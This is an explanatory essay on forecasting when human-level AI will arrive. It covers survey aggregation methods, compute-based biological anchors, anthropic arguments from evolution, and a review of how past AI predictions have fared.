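Each person in the AI Impacts surveys gives three points, such as a 10% chance in 10 years, 50% in 30 and 90% in 100. To get a full arrival distribution, AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to them:

F(t) = (1 ÷ Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

F(t) is the probability of arrival within t years, k sets the curve's shape, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. When k is 1, the chance of arrival stays the same each year until it happens. AI Impacts uses a computer to find the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three points, then averages everyone's curves in each year. The published 50% date is when this average reaches 50%.

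The curve can extend far beyond the respondent's answers. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 7% chance within 10 years, 13% within 20 and 30% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1 and a yearly chance of about 0.7% fits these answers almost perfectly. It puts her 50% date 98 years away and her 90% date 324 years away, though she was asked only about the first 50 years. This affects full automation most, because its 50% date in 2023 was 93 years away. A gamma curve also always approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that the milestone may never arrive.

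The way of combining people matters as well. Suppose three people each think arrival is equally likely every year, but their 50% dates are 10, 20 and 200 years away. Their 90% dates are then 33, 66 and 664 years away. Here are three reasonable ways to summarize them:

| Method | 50% date | 90% date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the median of their dates | 20 years | 66 years |
| Take the mean of their dates | 77 years | 255 years |
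| Average their curves, as AI Impacts does | 25 years | 347 years |

Averaging the curves gives a 50% date close to the median, because the third person can't lower the average probability by more than a third. But the 90% date depends almost entirely on her, since the other two are nearly certain that AGI has arrived long before then. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is a median of dates, whereas the AI Impacts dates come from averaged curves, so part of the difference between them may have nothing to do with what the researchers believe. AI Impacts has since published a report on the choice of method, Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

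### The 2026 expert panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them when AGI would arrive. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

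The panel's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as the person. AI Impacts' definition of HLMI is harder in some ways, since it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet more than a year before the panel, AI Impacts' respondents had given a date of 2042, so a stricter definition can't be the whole reason the panel's date is later.

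The dates of 2050 and 2047 also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 if it does. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of only 40% by 2050. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional one has to reach 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. So the experts' unconditional median is roughly 2057 or 2058. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

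The institute asked experts for the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Asking about a vote made sense because there is no agreed test for AGI, and a vote gives the question a definite answer. But it meant the experts were predicting when AGI would be recognized rather than when it would arrive, so someone who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks her colleagues will take five years to admit it has to say 2050.

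Answers of this kind are easy to misreport. In 2025 critics noticed that the institute had presented some results from an earlier questionnaire as ordinary probabilities. The experts had predicted on average that 23% of the panel would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030, which is different from giving the scenario a 23% chance. For example, experts who were certain that exactly 23% would choose it would also be certain that most of the panel would not. The institute corrected the wording.

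A poll of 103 researchers by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026 found disagreement even about whether AGI already exists. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Only 3.9% thought nobody could build one. But 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe both this and that AGI already exists or will within five years. The sample is small, and doing "a wide range" of tasks is a much lower standard than doing every non-physical occupation.

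Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has separate questions for an easier and a harder milestone. In July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The easier milestone combines a few tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The harder one adds a long Turing test with expert judges and requires the system to control a robot that assembles a model car. The two dates are only about four years apart, a much smaller gap than the one between tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts surveys. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, so they may be unusually interested in AI, but they have specific tests to think about.

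### How much of the range this explains

The effects vary a good deal in size:

| Comparison | Earlier date | Later date | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University in Asia or elsewhere (HLMI, 2023) | | | 11 years |
| Naming a year or a probability (HLMI, 2023) | 17 years away | 34 years away | 17 years |
| Leaving out "never" or counting it (Müller and Bostrom, 90%) | 2075 | About 2100 | About 25 years |
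| 90% or 99% of paid tasks (2018) | 25 years away | 50 years away | 25 years |
| Median or mean (Müller and Bostrom, 50%) | 2040 | 2081 | 41 years |
| All tasks or all occupations (2024) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |
| Median or mean (Müller and Bostrom, 90%) | 2075 | 2183 | 108 years |

None of these is close to five hundred years, and they overlap too much to add together. But changing both the milestone and the probability can move expert answers from five years to about 400, nearly the whole of Reese's range. Müller and Bostrom's median 10% date was 2022, five years after Reese interviewed Bostrom. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, full automation had a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122. A constant chance of about 0.57% a year fits both figures fairly well and puts the 90% date about 400 years away.

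Experts disagree even when they all answer the same question. Müller and Bostrom fixed both the milestone and the probability, yet the log-normal curve that matches their respondents' 50% dates puts the middle 90% of answers between about 3 and 250 years away. Ford's eighteen dates had a similar spread, from 11 to 182 years away.

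## How much computation it takes to match a brain

Survey wording explains only part of why forecasts differ. Two people who agree that the brain is a machine can still give dates centuries apart because they disagree about what a computer has to match. It may only have to do as much computation per second as a brain. Or it may also need the equivalent of a childhood and an education, or even have to repeat the evolution of every animal with a nervous system, which took roughly 10¹⁷ times as much computation as one upbringing.

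Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a computer's speed is the number it does each second, written FLOP/s. The estimates are so far apart that they are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

### Running a brain

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any task a brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts, and Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) describes four ways to estimate the number.

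Carlsmith puts the most weight on modelling how neurons signal to each other. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks a typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals reach synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to match the brain. Bostrom's high estimate is slightly above this range because in 1998 he assumed 100 signals a second at each synapse. Carlsmith thinks the range probably also covers the changes involved in learning. The brain has other kinds of signal too, but they are mostly slower, less precise or less common, and he doesn't expect them to add much.

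Another method, Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain that a program can imitate. His figure for the retina, 10⁹ calculations per second, gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, depending on whether one scales by weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion. Neural networks that predict its output more fully use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ for the whole brain, up to eight orders of magnitude above Moravec's lowest estimate.

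The brain's energy supply sets an upper limit on its computation. Under Landauer's principle, a law of physics, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's remaining method, which he discusses only briefly, uses the amount of information that travels between parts of the brain.

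Joseph Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. These are estimates of how much computation would be enough, and a more efficient design than the brain's might need less.

If Carlsmith is right, a single Nvidia H100 chip is probably fast enough to run a human-level mind, though such a mind might need more memory than one chip has.

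Copying a particular brain could take far more computing, because the copy may have to include biological details that an AI system could do without. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom set out the possibilities in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), their roadmap for the technology. For each level of detail, they estimated the computing power needed and the earliest year in which a supercomputer that powerful would cost $1 million:

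| What the simulation includes | FLOP/s | Earliest year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 2063 |
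| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

Most participants at the workshop behind the roadmap thought an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of small molecules. The computing power required for those two levels differs by seven orders of magnitude, and the projected dates for reaching them are 25 years apart. The whole table spans 28 orders of magnitude but only 103 years, because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the computing power available at a fixed price would grow tenfold about every 3.7 years.

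Hardware improved more slowly than the roadmap projected. By Carlsmith's figures, a $10,000 chip performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2020, so $1 million bought about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the roadmap projected for 2019. The roadmap's dates also cover only hardware, and nobody can yet scan a human brain in the detail that any of the lower rows would require.

### Producing one

An AI company that isn't copying a brain has to train its system by running it an enormous number of times and adjusting it along the way. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games against itself in training. The total FLOP used in training can therefore be a much bigger obstacle than the FLOP/s needed to run the finished system.

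*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses biology to estimate this total. Cotra was Carlsmith's colleague and built on his work. Her forecast is for transformative AI (TAI), a model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI isn't quite the same as AGI, but most readers have treated her forecast as roughly an AGI forecast.

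Her lowest estimate is based on the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. She thought machines would need about a thousand times more, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3 had already trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading without becoming transformative, and partly because babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution.

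Her highest estimate comes from evolution. She assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode worm, which does about 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time:

10²¹ creatures × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is nearly 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so rounding to 10¹⁶ changes the estimate by a factor of two at most. Assuming that all our ancestors were worms also makes little difference, because seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s do about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP every second, slightly less than the worms.

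Between these two are estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra thought such a network would use 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience and have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A data point lasts as long as it takes to tell whether an adjustment has helped. That may be about a second for a model learning to predict the next word, but it might be months for one learning to plan a long project. (METR's time horizons instead measure what a finished model can do.) Cotra considered any length from one second to 32 years plausible, and this was her biggest source of uncertainty. In the middle of the range, a data point lasts about nine hours, or 3 × 10⁴ seconds. Her total of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP then implies about 10¹⁴ data points.

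In the remaining case, training has to set only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (7.5 × 10⁸), because evolution shaped brains by changing genes. With one data point per parameter and about five years per data point, the formula gives 10³³ FLOP.

Cotra weighted each of these estimates, or anchors, by how likely she thought it was to be right. The medians in the table come from a summary by the research group Epoch AI.

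| What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, data points of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| The genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network, data points of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, data points of weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than evolution | | 10% |

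(Epoch AI gives 15% to the shortest data points and 20% to the longest. Cotra's text gives 20% to the shortest, and her 80% chance that the longest or something cheaper would be enough leaves 15% for the longest.)

The weights turn a list of guesses into a distribution:

P(enough computing by year t) = sum of [weight × P(that anchor's requirement is affordable by t)]

Cotra spread each anchor over many orders of magnitude. She then ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and made totals up to 10²⁷ less likely, reasoning that some company would already have built the system if it took so little computation. If each anchor were a single number instead, adding the weights from the top would give a 35% chance that 10³³ FLOP is enough and a 65% chance that 3 × 10³⁴ is, so the median would be at the middle network estimate.

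She combined this distribution with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

### From orders of magnitude to years

How long it takes to reach any of these totals depends on how fast the largest training runs grow:

years = log(FLOP required ÷ FLOP available) ÷ log(growth per year)

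As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is 500 times the unadjusted lifetime figure but 14.3 orders of magnitude below the evolution figure. The table below assumes that algorithms don't improve.

| FLOP required | Fivefold growth a year | Doubling every 18 months | 10% growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁸ (lifetime, adjusted) | 2 years | 6 years | 31 years |
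| 10³² (network, shortest data points) | 8 years | 26 years | 128 years |
| 3 × 10³⁴ (network, middle) | 11 years | 39 years | 188 years |
| 10³⁷ (network, longest) | 15 years | 51 years | 249 years |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 20 years | 71 years | 345 years |

If growth stays at fivefold a year, all the anchors fall within 19 years of each other, so it hardly matters which one is right. At 10% a year, they are spread over more than three centuries. Two people could accept everything Cotra wrote about brains and evolution and still disagree by 325 years about when companies can match evolution's computation, because one expects fivefold growth to continue and the other expects it to fall to 10%.

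The computation used in the largest training runs can't keep growing fivefold a year for long without much cheaper chips. Epoch AI reports that Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years. Even with that decline, the cost of the largest run would have to grow 3.8-fold a year. If it was $500 million in 2025, it would be about $80 trillion nine years later, which is most of what the world produces in a year, and the run would reach only about 10³³ FLOP.

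Growth of 10% a year is a very low estimate for the near future, but it could be realistic once budgets have stopped rising and chips are near their physical limits. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would stop falling after it had dropped by a factor of a million, and that nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest country's GDP on one run. For the United States this is about $300 billion, or 600 times the $500 million above. The lower price and higher spending together provide roughly nine of the 14.3 orders of magnitude, so better algorithms would have to provide the other five. A forecaster who doubts that algorithms can improve that much should think it quite possible that nobody will ever match evolution's total.

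### If evolution could do it

Evolution is also the basis of an argument that AGI can't be too hard to build. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. So it is not very hard for an evolutionary process to produce human intelligence.
3. If so, engineers can do it too, either by designing a system more cleverly than evolution did or by running a similar search on a computer.
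4. They will therefore probably succeed before long.

The version with a computer search needs an enormous amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons, increased this to 10²⁵ to include other animals, and calculated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The top of the range follows from their inputs, but the bottom seems to be a mistake. Their least demanding neuron model takes about 1 FLOP/s, and 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ years × 1 FLOP/s gives 10³⁴. Running at that speed for a year would take 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to what Cotra calculated from worms.

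The fastest computer in 2012 performed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to improve tenfold. At that pace, reaching 10³⁴ FLOP/s would take 121 years, and 10⁴⁴ would take 188. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, because evolution also selected for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so they doubted that this version of the argument works.

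The step from 1 to 2 has a subtler problem, because the fact that we evolved may not be evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Even if intelligence appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who wondered about it would live on a planet where it did appear. They would therefore find that their ancestors evolved intelligence, whether that was easy or nearly impossible.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand people will exist, and you find yourself existing. Under the self-indication assumption, you should favour the thousand by 100 to 1, because more people means more chances for you to be one of them. If the assumption is right, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, since planets with observers would then be far more common. Shulman and Bostrom point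 out that this conclusion hardly depends on biological evidence, which some people will find suspicious.

Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Every observer evolved somewhere, so the fact that we evolved isn't evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. We need evidence that could have been absent even though we exist, such as abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also use tools and have good memories. Crows and elephants became clever separately too. So it probably doesn't take extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal. However, all of these animals inherited neurons from that ancestor, and only one species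 has reached human-level intelligence.

The timing of human evolution is also evidence of how many improbable steps intelligence required. Suppose it required n steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where all the steps happen in time, the chance that the last one has happened by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have had another 1.1 billion habitable years left when people appeared. With seven such steps, only (4.5 ÷ 5.6)⁷, or about 22%, of successful planets would have produced intelligence this early. With twenty, only about 1% would have. So there were probably not many such steps, and it is very unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

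Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't defeat it. The self-indication assumption supports the argument strongly, and the self-sampling assumption perhaps moderately. Their conclusion supports the view that a program with human abilities can be found, but it doesn't indicate when. The evolution anchor doesn't account for the selection effect, because it counts the computation on only one planet. If intelligence evolves on one such planet in a million, repeating the search reliably would take about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. If available computation doubles every 18 months, the extra factor of a million adds 30 years.

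### Are these comparisons any use?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for decades about the dangers of AI, thinks such comparisons are almost useless for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) uses invented conversations to argue that people have been making the same mistake since at least 1988. That year, Moravec forecast human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match the brain's computing speed. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without producing human-level AI. Others later used the total computation performed by evolution instead, and Cotra replaced that with the computation needed to train a neural network. Yudkowsky thinks each of them corrected the previous person's number but kept the faulty method.

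He compares this to forecasting AGI from power consumption. Nobody would expect AGI to arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. Brains and computers use power so differently that the comparison is useless, and he thinks the same is true of computation. In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing AGI takes at each level of knowledge, and only the first can be graphed reliably.

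The electricity comparison goes too far, because using more computing power has made AI systems more capable. Epoch AI notes that many techniques invented decades ago only became competitive once researchers had enough computing power. But Yudkowsky has a good point that an estimate based on the best method known today will usually be too high, since researchers rarely forget a more efficient method once they have found one.

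Cotra could answer that she had allowed for better algorithms. Epoch AI also suggests treating her result as a soft upper bound, since training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, and a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it makes 2052 harder to justify as a median, because a median should be as likely to be too early as too late. Yudkowsky raised this objection.

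He also doubted her estimate of algorithmic progress. She thought better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a fixed result every two to three years. At that rate, he calculated, someone using 2006 methods could have matched the Go program AlphaGo with only 8 to 16 times as much computing, which he found absurd.

Later measurements suggest that he was right to doubt it. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check Tom Davidson's newer version of Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson had been fairly accurate about spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200%. They expected effective computing, which also includes hardware and spending, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

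Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model. In her main source, researchers found that the computing needed to reach a fixed score at labelling photographs halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of 68% a year, but she assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a broader task to be harder. Alexander explains that later research found the opposite, because an old, easy task has less room for improvement than the most advanced systems do.

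When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. A rough check gives a similar answer. Any given increase happens 1.85 times as fast with 10.7-fold growth as with 3.6-fold growth, so a 23-year wait from 2020 shrinks to about 12 years and ends in 2032. The same correction moves Cotra's median from 2052 to about 2037. Her date is later partly because she left out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which Davidson included.

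Alexander thinks the anchors have held up reasonably well. He thinks the most plausible one is a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days. It is near the middle of Cotra's range, so removing all the others would hardly change her forecast, though he admits this could be luck. He also says Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, although the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky thought might bring it hadn't appeared by February 2026. Yudkowsky had given few dates. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier article on the dispute, mentions only that Yudkowsky had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

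Better growth figures suggest when the anchors will be tested, but they don't show that the anchors are right, because nobody will know how much computing AGI takes until someone builds it. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year from 2020 to 2025, the largest training run of 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If that effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs would pass the lowest network anchor in 2028, the middle one around the end of 2030 and the evolution anchor in 2037. Growth would probably slow well before 2037, since the computing actually used would have to increase nearly three-millionfold by then. If the largest runs pass the middle anchor and AGI still seems far away, forecasters should put more weight on the higher anchors.

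## How past forecasts have fared

Nobody can check the biological anchors until someone builds AGI, but people have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. No group of forecasters has been right about the date of AGI often enough to justify trusting it and ignoring the rest, though some have done much better than others on shorter-term questions.

### Ninety-five predictions

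Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reviewed 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, reduced each of these to a single year. He used the 50% date if the forecaster gave one, the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the median answer if the source was a poll. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or a superintelligent system, he usually used that date unchanged.

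These rules can make a vague forecast look definite. Muehlhauser (2016) found that in 1977 John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, told a reporter that artificial general intelligence would take "five to 500 years". Under the midpoint rule, this counts as a forecast of 2229. Reese's range is therefore forty years older than his interview with Bostrom, and McCarthy gave both ends of it himself.

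The predicted dates were widely scattered, but the most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 34 of the 95 predictions. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and the waits they predicted clustered around the same length as those in the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala thought recent forecasters might therefore be repeating old mistakes. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the failed group was bound to contain mostly short waits. A forecast made in 1965 could have failed by 2012 if it predicted a wait of 20 years, but not if it predicted 60. Forecasters working half a century apart can also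 predict the same wait for quite different reasons.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert judgement without further reasons. An AI researcher who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and Brooks, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

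Armstrong then compared four groups:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People who work on AGI chose the 10-to-25-year range twice as often as other AI researchers did. As in the surveys, the difference may come from what AGI researchers know or from the kind of person who chooses to work on AGI. We can't tell which from the table, because most of the dates are still in the future.

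The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of the individual forecasts and found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, or one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Its compilers worked for an institute with ties to that circle, so they may have missed forecasts by other researchers.

### Has the answer always been 20 to 25 years?

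The collected predictions give some support to Reese's remark that the consensus has always been 20 to 25 years, since the largest cluster is roughly there. But nearly two thirds fall outside the range of 16 to 25 years, and most of the predictions are public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than researchers' answers to polls.

A 1972 poll is harder to reconcile with Reese's remark. The British AI researcher Donald Michie published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. About 27% expected a computer with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) gives the median answer as 50 years, which meant 2022. Respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so some who expected it in 35 years may have rounded up. If the middle group's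 actual estimates were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median was about 42 years, still far beyond Reese's 25.

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie gave few details of the method, and it isn't clear that he ran the poll himself. Even so, the poll is better evidence of what the field believed than the famous quotations. Grace counted 63 respondents, while the collection has only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Armstrong's rule for polls reduced all of Michie's respondents to a single entry, weighted no more than one person's remark to a journalist.

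Researchers then mostly stopped giving dates. The collection has only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computer power. The AI boom of the early 1980s centered largely on expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow problem. Muehlhauser found little sign that people expected these systems to lead to human-level AI soon. In the main surveys since 2012, the median predicted wait has ranged from 18 to 45 years.

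A weaker version of Reese's remark may be true. In a companion report, Muehlhauser (2016) suggests that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unreasonable and anything later seems overconfident. He also noticed that the median published forecast had moved about one year later each year.

The predicted date for AGI can keep receding without the forecast being wrong. If AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is 20 years, and it will still be 20 years next year if AGI hasn't arrived. But someone who had believed this since 1956 would have seen 60 years pass without AGI by 2016, which had only a one-in-eight chance of happening at that rate. By then they should have suspected that 3.4% had been too high for most of the period.

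### The early failures

Some early forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent" machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

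The most quoted failure is Simon's claim that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to his 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep an advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face work with others. But Simon was writing there about comparative advantage, or who should do which job, and people could keep those jobs even if machines were able to do them all. His claim about what machines would be able to do was false whether the twenty years ended in 1980 or 1985.

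In 1970 *Life* magazine attributed an even more extreme forecast to Minsky, that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. His denial is plausible, because the journalist, Brad Darrach, misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Other leading researchers were more careful. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped organize the 1956 Dartmouth project, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Most early papers give no date, and optimists had more reason to write one down. The failed forecasts are therefore good evidence against the judgment of a few confident people, but weaker evidence that AI researchers as a group are always too optimistic.

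### Lessons from famous cases

It would be useful to know in advance which forecasters to believe. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to judge five well-known cases by what people could have known at the time. (They also repeated the faulty comparison of experts with non-experts, which Grace had not yet corrected.)

In their 1955 proposal, the organizers of the Dartmouth project thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They were about as expert as anyone could be at the time. They had divided the problem into sensible parts, and computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do before. But nobody yet knew that understanding an ordinary sentence would be much harder for a machine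 than difficult arithmetic.

Hubert Dreyfus had no training in artificial intelligence when he compared the field to alchemy in 1965. He correctly predicted that its optimism would fade, and he gave good reasons, such as the ambiguity of ordinary language. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that by any reasonable standard of the time, people should have trusted the Dartmouth group more than Dreyfus, though doing so would have misled them. But Dreyfus went too far in suggesting that digital computers might be near their limit.

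Kurzweil is the forecaster with the most predictions to check. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009 in enough detail to yield 172 separate claims. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of them, counting a claim as true if it had come true by 2011:

| Verdict | Share of assessments |
| --- | --- |
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
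| Could not classify | 11% |

Armstrong and colleagues were impressed that 42% of Kurzweil's predictions were true or weakly true, since many were quite specific. But reviews that Kurzweil commissioned counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one case and 127 of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues inferred that his method of extending exponential trends in computing deserves more trust than his judgement, because he doesn't seem to learn from his misses.

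The remaining cases, Searle's Chinese room and Steve Omohundro's paper on how advanced AI systems might behave, don't involve dates. Across all five cases, Armstrong and colleagues found that the forecasters were overconfident and that explicit models did better than intuition. Muehlhauser mentions Mullins's much larger 2012 review of technology forecasts, which also suggests that extending measured trends is usually more accurate than asking experts.

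Bostrom's 1998 forecast of computer speed was good, but it couldn't be used to predict when anyone would have the right program. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which is steady work that people can schedule fairly well, and "insight", which means waiting for an idea nobody has had. McCarthy thought AI needed both, in the proportion of "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the insight coming first.

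### Milestones that came early

Forecasters have recently made mistakes in the other direction. The researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey expected AI to outperform people at writing high-school essays by 2026, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* ChatGPT was writing passable ones in late 2022. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts for many smaller milestones with what happened. These are some of them:

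| Milestone | Forecast | Reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write Python code for standard algorithms such as quicksort | 2026 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite right answer | 2026 | 2022 |
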